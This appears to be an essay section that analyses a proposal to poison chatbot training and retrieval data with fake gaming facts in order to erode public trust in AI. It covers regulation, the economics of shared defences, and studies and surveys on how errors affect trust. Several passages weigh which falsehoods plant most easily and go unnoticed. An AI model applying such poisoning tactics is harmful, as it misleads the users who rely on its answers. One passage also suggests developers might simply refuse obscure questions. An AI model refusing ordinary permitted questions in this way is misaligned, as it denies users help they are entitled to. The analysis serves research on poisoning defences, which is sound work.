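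The EU's AI Act deals with data poisoning directly, but only for some systems. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper's account of data poisoning, explains that Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 10 sets rules for checking where the data came from. High-risk systems include many that companies use for purposes such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, but not an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about games. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data, but none requires them to describe a speedrunning route correctly.

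The rules for high-risk systems might still help speedrunners indirectly. A company that builds a hiring system on another developer's model could ask for evidence that the training corpus was protected against poisoning. If the developer built a better filter to satisfy that customer, the filter would also process pages about games.

The law therefore gives a poisoner a reason to avoid real people and companies. Lawyers could get involved over a false story about the vice-president, but probably not over one about watering bricks. *Envenenar la IA* also notes a debate about whether poisoners could be liable if a model they had altered harmed someone else.

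### Shared filters and clean datasets

Developers could save money by sharing defences, because a list of fake gaming pages, a tested filter or a clean dataset costs about the same to produce whether one company uses it or fifty do. Economists call something a public good if it is hard to stop anyone from using it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. A dataset that anyone can download for free fits this description.

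Companies tend to supply too few public goods. Suppose ten developers of equal size each give 60,000 wrong answers about a game and each lose $12,000 as a result, or $120,000 altogether. A clean dataset that would prevent all the errors costs $50,000. Each developer would save only $12,000 by producing it, so none does. If one developer had half the market, it would save $60,000 and have reason to pay for the dataset, which the others could then use for free.

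Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses this problem for computer systems. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a system works when the people responsible put in a total effort of *x*. Party 1 gains *v*₁ if it works and pays *c*₁ for each unit of effort. Working alone, it stops when another unit would bring it no more than the unit costs:

*v*₁*P*′(*x*) = *c*₁

Here *P*′(*x*) is the improvement from one more unit of effort, which shrinks as effort grows. If a second party gains *v*₂ from the same system, both together would want the work to continue until

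(*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*) = *c*₁,

assuming that party 1 can do it most cheaply. That requires more effort than party 1 would choose for itself. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, the other contributes nothing, and the total is still too low.

Public trust in AI could depend on the worst chatbot rather than on developers' total effort. If one popular chatbot recommends fake shortcuts and players conclude that all chatbots do, careful developers can't protect their reputations by improving their own models. Varian calls this the weakest-link case, in which the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is, and adding parties tends to make it less reliable. An open-weight developer with no revenue could be that party. This is the most favourable situation for ferguess_k's plan, because no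 developer could prevent the loss of trust alone.

A fine could correct the incentive in principle. Varian shows that when total effort matters, the authorities should fine the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply, and the fine should equal the failure's cost to everyone else. The errors cost the developer with a tenth of the market $1,200 and the rest of the industry $10,800. With the fine, that developer would face the full $12,000 and make the $5,000 repair. In the weakest-link case, Varian recommends making a party pay only if it took less care than a set standard. Neither method would be practical for speedrunning, because a regulator would first have to know the right route and estimate how much the wrong one had reduced trust.

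Anderson and Moore's survey of the economics of information security treats effects on outsiders as one of the field's basic concepts. Anderson gives Varian's example of computer owners who might gladly pay $100 for software that protects their own machines but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals using those machines to attack Amazon. Similarly, a developer may pay to clean its own training corpus but refuse to help clean everyone else's.

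Publishing a filter also has a drawback for defenders, because poisoners can test their pages against it before posting them. Some organisations publish useful material without expecting to profit, as the Allen Institute for AI has done with its training corpus and filters. A well-funded institute like this could produce a clean dataset about *Dark Souls* that no company would pay for, although it might decide to spend the money on medical data instead.

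### What spam filtering suggests about the future

lepus had suggested that AI developers might lose interest in fighting poison, as email providers supposedly had with spam. Another commenter on Hacker News, scythe, had a different explanation for the spam that now gets through. In scythe's view, providers had moved from judging messages statistically to letting large senders through if they had a reasonable opt-out policy on paper. Neither commenter offered figures, but scythe's explanation has a clear parallel in AI. A developer could save effort by accepting text from large publishers and ignoring small forums.

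Email providers get a constant supply of labelled examples because people recognise most spam at once and can report it with a click. AI developers lack this advantage because players can't report a fake route as easily. Spam also has to sell something or persuade the reader to open a link, so it often contains recognisable clues that a fake route doesn't need to include.

Spammers get much quicker feedback than people who poison training data. vidarh pointed out in the thread that spammers can open many Gmail accounts and check which messages arrive. A poisoner who targets training may wait months for a new model and then be unable to tell why the attempt failed. Germain found that manipulating retrieval involves no such delay.

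Google's recent work on spam fits lepus's prediction poorly, at least so far. In June 2026, Google began its second spam update of the year, which enforces the policy covering AI answers. But Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* cites Cornell Tech research in which a single planted comment could change what an AI recommended. Removing a whole site is a poor way to deal with one bad comment on an honest page. The update also doesn't correct falsehoods that a model has already learned in training.

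### General repairs

A general repair can be worthwhile even when no single obscure topic would justify it. Suppose a better system for choosing sources costs $2 million and lowers the error rate by three percentage points on 10,000 subjects, each with 200,000 questions. At a cent per wrong answer, the saving on one subject is

200,000 × 0.03 × $0.01 = $60,

and on all of them $600,000. That isn't enough. But if the same system saves another $3 million on medicine, law and programming, the developer will build it, and the 10,000 obscure subjects benefit at little extra cost.

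Anderson makes a similar argument about software. The attacker usually has the advantage because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. One way for the defender to overcome this is to fix many weaknesses at once. If half of a program's security-critical bugs are of the same type, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might remove all of those bugs without the developer having to find each one.

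Better retrieval could fill this role for chatbots, except on subjects where fake sources outnumber all others. Checking each answer against its sources wouldn't catch errors on those subjects either, because the answer would match the fake source.

Such checks also use resources every time they run. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* predicts that companies will apply them selectively, starting with the questions most likely to lead to lawsuits. It also suggests that companies might stop answering questions about private individuals and small businesses. A developer could do the same for obscure games, since refusing to recommend a route would take much less work than finding the right one.

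## What seeing an error does to a user's trust

Suppose the developer does nothing and the chatbot keeps recommending the fake *Dark Souls* shortcut. Trust falls only if players discover that the shortcut is fake and blame the chatbot. Even then, they may keep using the chatbot, so trust must be distinguished from reliance, which is how far a person acts on a system's answers, whatever they say about the system. ferguess_k's plan is about trust, but a user who complains about chatbots and still asks them everything does their developers very little harm.

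### Who notices a false answer

A newcomer to a subject can judge an answer by little except how it reads. *Large Language Models and User Trust* (2024), a conceptual paper about health care, argues that experts can check and correct a chatbot's answer, while people who ask because they lack the knowledge may accept a persuasive falsehood. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) reports that this happened with people who asked AI assistants for help with software. ChatGPT's instructions to one participant included a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist, and the participant went on trusting ChatGPT. With another assistant, 14 of 16 participants assumed that an answer was right because it was well formatted.

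In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. This helps a poisoner, because the chatbot can polish badly written false information. For example, it can turn a clumsy forum post about a fake game shortcut into a tidy numbered list.

People also overrate the work they do with a chatbot's help. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments in which about 500 participants used AI. ChatGPT improved their performance, but they still overestimated how well they had done. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, and some accepted wrong advice or overrode correct advice. People who believe a task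 went well have little reason to check for false answers.

Experts notice more, though perhaps less than the Hacker News argument needs. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among its judgements and asked experts how far they agreed with each one. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. If *e* is the share of answers that are false, the share that seems false to such an expert is

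0.44*e* + 0.10(1 − *e*) = 0.10 + 0.34*e*.

If the same rates applied to speedrunners, and poisoning raised the share of false answers about their game from 5% to 35%, the share that seemed false to them would rise from about 12% to 22%, only about a third of the actual increase. A speedrunner who knows a route by heart would surely judge answers about it more accurately than this, since judging a teaching video is partly a matter of opinion, but would also have the least reason to ask.

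Recognising an error had little effect on how often the experts in *EduPanel* revised their ratings. They rated the videos themselves, then saw the AI's ratings and could change their own. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

Even a player who tries the false route and fails may not realise that the chatbot was wrong. Speedrunning tricks often need precise timing, so a beginner may practise a non-existent shortcut for two hours and give up, blaming their own execution. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that users of generative AI face considerable uncertainty about whether they or the tool caused a mistake.

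### Why the poisoners' two aims conflict

kibwen's second aim, to keep obscure knowledge from anyone who asks only chatbots, needs errors that people miss, whereas ferguess_k's plan needs errors that they see. If 1,000 players receive the fake route and a share *r* of them recognise it at once, then 1,000*r* have a reason to trust the chatbot less and 1,000(1 − *r*) go on to follow it. With *r* at 10%, the campaign misleads 900 players and annoys 100. Anything that raises one number lowers the other.

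The two aims also call for different falsehoods. A poisoner who wants to deny knowledge needs something plausible that the user will never test, such as an invented backstory for a minor character. To cause distrust, a better choice is a claim that the user will quickly and easily recognize as false.

There are two partial ways around the conflict. A player who wastes an evening on the fake shortcut before finding out has been both misled and put off, but this can happen to the same person only a few times before they stop asking the chatbot. Alternatively, newcomers could follow the error while experts spot it and lose trust. But ferguess_k's plan works best if the experts complain loudly, and then the newcomers will hear about it.

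Missed errors may raise trust, because a newcomer who gets a fluent false answer and never checks it will probably count it as another success. If users caught errors at the same rate as the experts in *EduPanel*, they would mistake 56 of every 100 false answers for correct ones.

### Trust in algorithms before and after they err

The best-known evidence that visible errors drive people away predates chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done, and could get help from a statistical model that was more accurate than they were.

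Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 students, some made their own, some did both, and some did neither. Those who saw or made predictions learned the right answer each time. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more on average ($1.78 against $1.38).

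The same thing happened when people predicted how many airline passengers left each US state, where their error was almost twice the model's. Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both sets of predictions, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even participants who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results.

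Dietvorst and colleagues measured trust separately, by asking people to rate their confidence in the model from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Across the four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model's predictions lowered confidence in it by about 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations, judging from the test statistics. Seeing a person make larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four.

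Reliance on the model fell by more than the confidence ratings can explain. Most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. A survey that measured only confidence would have underestimated the effect.

Logg and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured reliance as

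weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

The weight a participant gave to advice was scored from 0, for somebody who ignored it, to 1, for somebody who adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Somebody who first guessed 143 pounds would on average have moved to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared when participants predicted the popularity of songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive.

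The results are compatible because the set-ups differ. Logg and colleagues' participants had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, so they had not seen it err. People in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model's results were also willing to use it. The alternative to the algorithm matters too. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any past results, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

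The experiments give ferguess_k some support. People start out willing to rely on an algorithm and can become less willing after seeing its mistakes. But Dietvorst and colleagues made every error impossible to miss, whereas users can overlook a real chatbot's errors.

Experts are again a poor target, because the people best able to recognise an error may also be those who rely least on advice to begin with. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on forecasts that included political events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

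### How much reliance generative AI loses

Anthis and colleagues ran a more recent test with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents for a successful diagram. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so the bid measures their reliance on the tool.

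| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the 50-cent reward by the share of attempts that succeeded. Between the first row and the last, four extra failures reduced this value by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants bid cautiously even after nine successes out of ten, perhaps because they would have to write the instructions themselves. Every group saw at least one failure, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the first failure lowers bids.

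One poisoned topic would change a user's experience far less than this. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot 100 questions, ten of them about an anime series on which poisoning has raised the error rate from 5% to 35%. The teenager will receive only

10 × 0.30 = 3

extra false answers, and may not notice all of them. The experiment moved the failure rate from 10% to 50% and told participants about every failure, and bids still fell by less than a quarter.

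Users' own accounts are similarly mixed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked roughly 200 people how false answers had affected their trust in chatbots. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen significantly for 31%. Some of the last group had not known that chatbots make things up, and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. This suggests that errors reduce trust most among people who don't expect them. One participant who did expect them described "Great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism", and another wrong answer is unlikely to lower that person's trust.

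### Mistakes that no person would make

Some errors hurt trust more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI as they would a person. If a person fails at something easy, we infer that they will fail at harder things too. But an AI may be bad at some easy tasks and good at many hard ones, so the same inference can be wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux first tested this with school mathematics problems. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve one problem, learned whether it had solved another, and then revised their estimate. They lowered it more after a failure on a problem that was easy for people, although difficulty for people did not predict how ChatGPT did on these problems.

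The next experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. The participants, all parents or expecting a child, saw Dewey give useless answers. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when somebody had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw answers that were equally useless but odder, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Trust fell 75% more in the group that saw the odd answers. At the end, 39% of that group chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

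Few people in either group went on to use Dewey. The shares were 1.3% (about 6 of 454 people) and 3.3% (about 15 of 451). The difference was barely statistically significant, and such small numbers make it much weaker evidence than the choice of link.

Ratings of an AI that looks for people on railway tracks follow the same pattern. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), most of the drop in ratings came from the AI making a mistake at all. Missing somebody who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing somebody whom a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 more.

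Anthis and colleagues also expected easy failures to reduce reliance more, but they did not find this effect. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing the tool fail at simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail at complicated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their stated expectations of AI did fall slightly more after the simple failures. So the evidence is good that foolish-looking errors lower people's stated opinion of an AI more than other errors do, but conflicting on whether they also change what people do.

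A fake shortcut looks like an ordinary mistake, one that a chatbot might repeat from a mistaken guide and that a human player could also make. r/poisonai's claim that watering a brick makes a house grow should damage trust more if a chatbot repeats it. But Slocum and colleagues found that absurd claims are harder to plant when they contradict basic knowledge, so the errors most likely to get into a chatbot's answers are the plausible ones, which users are also most likely to forgive.

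### From one subject to another

ferguess_k's plan works only if a teenager who catches a chatbot getting an anime series wrong also trusts it less about everything else. Dreyfuss and Raux discuss an earlier study by Vafa and colleagues, in which people who learned how a language model had done in one subject generalised to only some others, such as from mathematics to physics but not to literature. By analogy, the teenager might doubt the chatbot on other anime, and perhaps on comics, but trust it no less with chemistry homework.

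That narrower conclusion would also be correct. If poisoners have corrupted only anime data, a chatbot's mistakes about anime are not evidence that it gets chemistry wrong. The plan depends on people drawing a broader conclusion than the evidence supports.

People sometimes generalise too broadly from an AI's successes as well as from its failures. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved about 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and other human touches, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a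 "black box". A teenager who has seen a chatbot do well on difficult homework may likewise be more inclined to trust what it says about anime.

#### The Gell-Mann amnesia conjecture

The novelist Michael Crichton thought people hardly generalise from errors. He described a reader who finds many mistakes in a newspaper article about their own field, then turns the page and believes the report on a subject they know nothing about. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had discussed it with him. It was an observation about newspaper readers, not an experimental result.

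If the same is true of chatbots, a speedrunner who recognizes the fake shortcut will still readily ask the chatbot for medical advice. Only experts would notice the errors, and they would distrust the chatbot only in their own field, where they can check its answers.

None of these experiments tests the conjecture directly. A direct test would recruit people who know one subject well and little about another, show half of them a chatbot's errors in the subject they know, and measure how closely each half then followed the chatbot's advice on the other subject. It would have to measure what people did as well as what they said, because the conjecture is about readers who know they should be suspicious but forget to be.

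*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* offers the closest evidence, which is mixed. The 49% of users whose trust hadn't changed fit the conjecture, though many may have expected errors from the start. But one participant said they would "never trust ChatGPT" on important questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. This is the reverse of Gell-Mann amnesia, because this user is most suspicious of answers they can't check. However, they may not behave as they said they would when they have a worrying symptom.

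The finding about mathematics and literature gives the conjecture some support, since it suggests that people judge reliability separately for subjects that seem unrelated. How broadly they define a subject would matter a great deal to a poisoner. Errors about video games might reduce users' trust in a chatbot on entertainment in general, only on games, or only on *Dark Souls*.

### From one chatbot to the rest

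Distrust can also spread from one system to another, and here the evidence supports ferguess_k better. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in government, for example to decide who receives disability benefits. Participants who learned that one algorithm had failed expected a different algorithm to fail too, and they made this inference more readily about algorithms than about people.

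Longoni and colleagues explain this by people's tendency to see members of their own group as individuals and outsiders as much alike. When 300 people rated from 1 to 7 how far various agents belonged to their own group, humans averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. People therefore hold a civil servant's mistake mainly against that civil servant, but hold an algorithm's mistake against algorithms in general. One of the studies emphasised how different the systems were from each other, and the researchers treat its results as further evidence for this explanation.

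If an error in one chatbot also lowered users' trust in other chatbots, each developer would have less reason to repair its own errors. Generalizing in this way is more reasonable for chatbots than for government software. Government agencies buy or build their systems separately, so a failure in one is little evidence of a failure in another. Chatbots learn from much of the same web, so a fake shortcut that has reached one may well have reached others.

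These findings may not fully apply to chatbots. The studies compared algorithms with people, and distrust could spread more easily among algorithms than among people and still not spread very far. Participants also judged government systems with no distinct public identity, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are competing brands whose users often have a favourite. A company that advertises how much its chatbot differs from the others may be blamed less for the others' mistakes.

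If an error makes users distrust other chatbots on the same subject but does little to their trust on other subjects, a teenager who notices a poisoned answer about anime would conclude that all chatbots are bad at anime and keep using them for everything else.

### How trust comes back

Even a user who loses trust may regain it, because the chatbot keeps answering other questions correctly. Take a user who simply keeps count. After *N* answers, a share *p* of which were right, the chatbot makes a mistake and then gives *k* correct answers in a row. Its record is back to where it was when

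(*pN* + *k*) / (*N* + 1 + *k*) = *p*, which gives *k* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

After a mistake, a chatbot that had been right 90% of the time needs nine correct answers to return to that rate, and one that had been right 99% of the time needs 99. Errors should therefore do more lasting harm to trust in a very reliable chatbot, but someone who asks ten questions a day would receive 99 answers within ten days.

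Real users probably don't weigh successes and failures so evenly. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model's good predictions along with its bad ones, and many still abandoned it. Dhuliawala and colleagues have studied how trust recovers after a system recommends wrong answers to mathematics or trivia questions. Anthis and colleagues mention that work but think it is unclear how far results from such simple recommendations apply to generative AI, where people write open-ended requests and return to the same tool many times.

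For trust to recover, users must also believe that the later answers are correct. They can check answers on subjects they know, but on other subjects they are likely to count any fluent answer as a success. The errors they miss will therefore help to restore the trust they lost over the errors they caught.

Corrections may help if they show that the system can learn. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Berger and colleagues in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than on a person, unless the algorithm could learn. A developer that corrects the fake shortcut and tells the player who reported it might therefore keep that player.

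If a player objects to the shortcut, the chatbot itself may apologise and withdraw it. But the conversation normally does not change the model's parameters, so the chatbot can recommend the same shortcut the next day. A player who notices this has seen the error twice and has evidence that the chatbot did not learn from it.

Giving people some control may also restore reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users have this kind of control because they can reword a question, reject part of an answer or supply a missing fact. A speedrunner who knows that one shortcut is fake can tell the chatbot to leave it out and keep the rest of the route.

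## Whether visible errors have changed public trust and use

AI use has kept rising in the United States. If visible errors had turned large numbers of people against AI, surveys ought to show falling trust and, eventually, falling use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Pew changed its questions in 2026, so the last increase is less certain than the earlier ones, but ChatGPT use had already nearly doubled by 2025 under the old wording.

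Opinions of AI have moved up and down over the same period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

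Neither question is about wrong answers. Gallup also asked how well AI performs particular tasks, and those ratings improved. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults thought chatbots helped keep them informed and only 5% thought chatbots made them less informed. If errors were the main reason for the worsening mood, people should also have become more critical of AI's abilities.

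Other surveys measure trust more directly. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 76% of American adults thought they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time", according to Texas Scorecard. The University of Oxford says its Reuters Institute's Digital News Report covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The trade publication Press Gazette reports that a fifth of people in the 2026 edition trusted answers from chatbots. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people.

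| Survey | Place and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US, February 2026 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or none, up from 62% in 2024 |
| Gallup | US, 2026 | Whether AI does more harm than good | 39% say more harm, up from 31% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac | US, March 2026 | How often people can trust AI | 76% say hardly ever or only some of the time |
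| Digital News Report | 48 markets, 2026 | Trust in answers from chatbots | About 20% trust them |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% are willing |

These percentages measure different attitudes, so a fall in one doesn't necessarily mean a fall in another. Somebody can believe a chatbot's answers and still expect AI to harm society. People also rely on AI without saying they trust it. In the Melbourne study, only 46% of people were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly and 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, according to The New Times. The study also found that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Many of them must have discovered an error, yet regular use was still common.

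### Google's AI Overviews

The most famous visible errors came from Google's search engine. In May 2024 it began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd ones. One answer, based on an old Reddit joke, recommended adding non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Another, based on satire from *The Onion*, recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Both errors came from retrieval, and the people who wrote the jokes had not been trying to manipulate an AI.

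Google's head of search, Liz Reid, replied in a blog post at the end of the month. She said some of the screenshots were fake but acknowledged real errors. She blamed the advice about rocks on a data void, since hardly anyone had searched for the question before or written seriously about it. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire and forum posts as sources and restricting AI Overviews for some kinds of question.

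The errors about eating rocks were so visible that Google had reason to act within weeks, even though no business depends on correct answers on that topic. The changes did not end the problem, since Germain's hot-dog ranking later appeared in Google's answers too.

By February 2026, 60% of American adults in the Pew survey said they read AI summaries in search results. That is a large share given the feature's embarrassing start, but it is poor evidence of trust because Google puts the summaries where people are likely to read them anyway. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one, so some people may see a false summary without realising that an AI wrote it, and have no reason to blame AI for the mistake.

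It is hard to tell whether the pizza story reduced trust in AI Overviews. They had only just reached the general public, so most people had no settled opinion of them for the story to change. A survey two years later found that 60% of respondents read the summaries, but that share might have been higher if the launch had gone well.

### Errors in news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on the study with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had a serious sourcing problem, and 20% had a major accuracy problem. Gemini did worst, with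 significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% figure is therefore much higher than the share of answers that gave readers false information. The broadcasters also have a stake in the subject, because chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. In their report, the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over that use.

Even so, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Digital News Report. It doubled to 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea but stayed at 4% in the UK and 6% in the US. Press Gazette notes that the report considers low trust a possible reason for low use, and only 6% of people in the UK trusted chatbots' answers. This gives the fourth premise some support, but low use could also explain low trust, since people may distrust a news source they have never tried.

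The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the same survey that 44% of people who actively use chatbots for news trusted AI-generated news, about twice the share among the general public. These users receive the most errors, but they may not notice many of them, since only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources.

BBC audience research found that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. People who saw errors in AI summaries of the news blamed the news providers as well as the AI developers, even when the AI assistant had made the mistake.

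This could work against a group of speedrunners who plant a fake *Dark Souls* shortcut. If a chatbot finds the shortcut by web search and links to the speedrunners' forum, players may decide the forum is unreliable. A chatbot that learned the shortcut in training might not cite any page, so players would probably blame the forum less. Topic poisoning therefore suits ferguess_k's plan better than retrieval manipulation here, though it is much harder to do.

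### Software developers

Software developers use chatbots heavily and can often recognise wrong answers, because bad code may fail when they run it. They are therefore a better test than most of the public of whether visible errors change trust and use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

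Developers' trust in AI tools fell while their use of them rose. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 33% of developers trusted the tools' accuracy in 2025, down from 43% a year earlier. Stack Overflow (2025) reports that the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | Favourable view of AI tools |
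|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% (new wording) | New question | New question | 62% |

Stack Overflow cautions that adding a neutral option in 2025 shifted some of the answers. But a neutral option should draw people from both sides, so it can't easily explain the 15-point rise in distrust. The share who expressed neither trust nor distrust also fell, from 26% to 21%.

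Errors are a likely cause. Developers complained in 2025 about code that was "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found debugging AI-generated code time-consuming. When Stack Overflow asked why they would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks, 75.3% said they didn't trust AI's answers. This is the strongest evidence these surveys give for the fourth premise, although the errors affected the developers' own work, not an unimportant hobby.

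For the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow replaced the trust question with one about when developers trust AI's output. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48.0% trusted it when they could easily verify it and 16.3% only for low-risk tasks. Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not important decisions, and 6.6% trusted it for important decisions too. The survey found that 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks.

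Stack Overflow counts everyone with some level of trust, 87% in total, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is misleading because a developer who trusts AI only after checking its work could reasonably have answered "distrust" in 2025 and would now count among the 87%. We can't tell from the new figures whether trust in accuracy recovered.

The figures for use also need to be read with care. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the Stack Overflow survey question used to cover AI in a developer's "development process" and now covers AI in their role at work. Stack Overflow recruits participants mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so developers who visit the site often are more likely to take part. Some developers have stopped visiting because they ask a chatbot instead, so the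 participants may not be typical.

A survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, also found widespread use. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report on the survey, 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool in their jobs. While 58% spent longer reviewing AI-generated work and 42% spent longer correcting or rewriting it, 76% of regular users said that AI made coding and development faster.

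A simple calculation shows how a developer can distrust a tool and still be right to use it. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the time a right answer saves, and *c* the time a wrong answer wastes. Using the tool saves time overall if

(1 − *e*)*s* > *ec*, or *e* < *s*/(*s* + *c*).

If a right answer saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes ten, the developer gains as long as fewer than two-thirds of the answers are wrong. A speedrunner who saves ten minutes with a good route but loses two hours to a fake one should stop asking for routes once more than 10/130, or about 8%, are false. The speedrunner would still have no reason to stop using the chatbot for chemistry homework or code.

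Developers seem to make this kind of distinction. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, compared with 20% who used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In 2025, 35% visited Stack Overflow after trouble with an AI's answer. Distrust may have made developers check more and choose tasks more carefully, without making them give up AI.

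### Young people

Young adults have become more hostile to AI, as ferguess_k hoped. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believed that AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. The increase since 2025 was the largest of any age group. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

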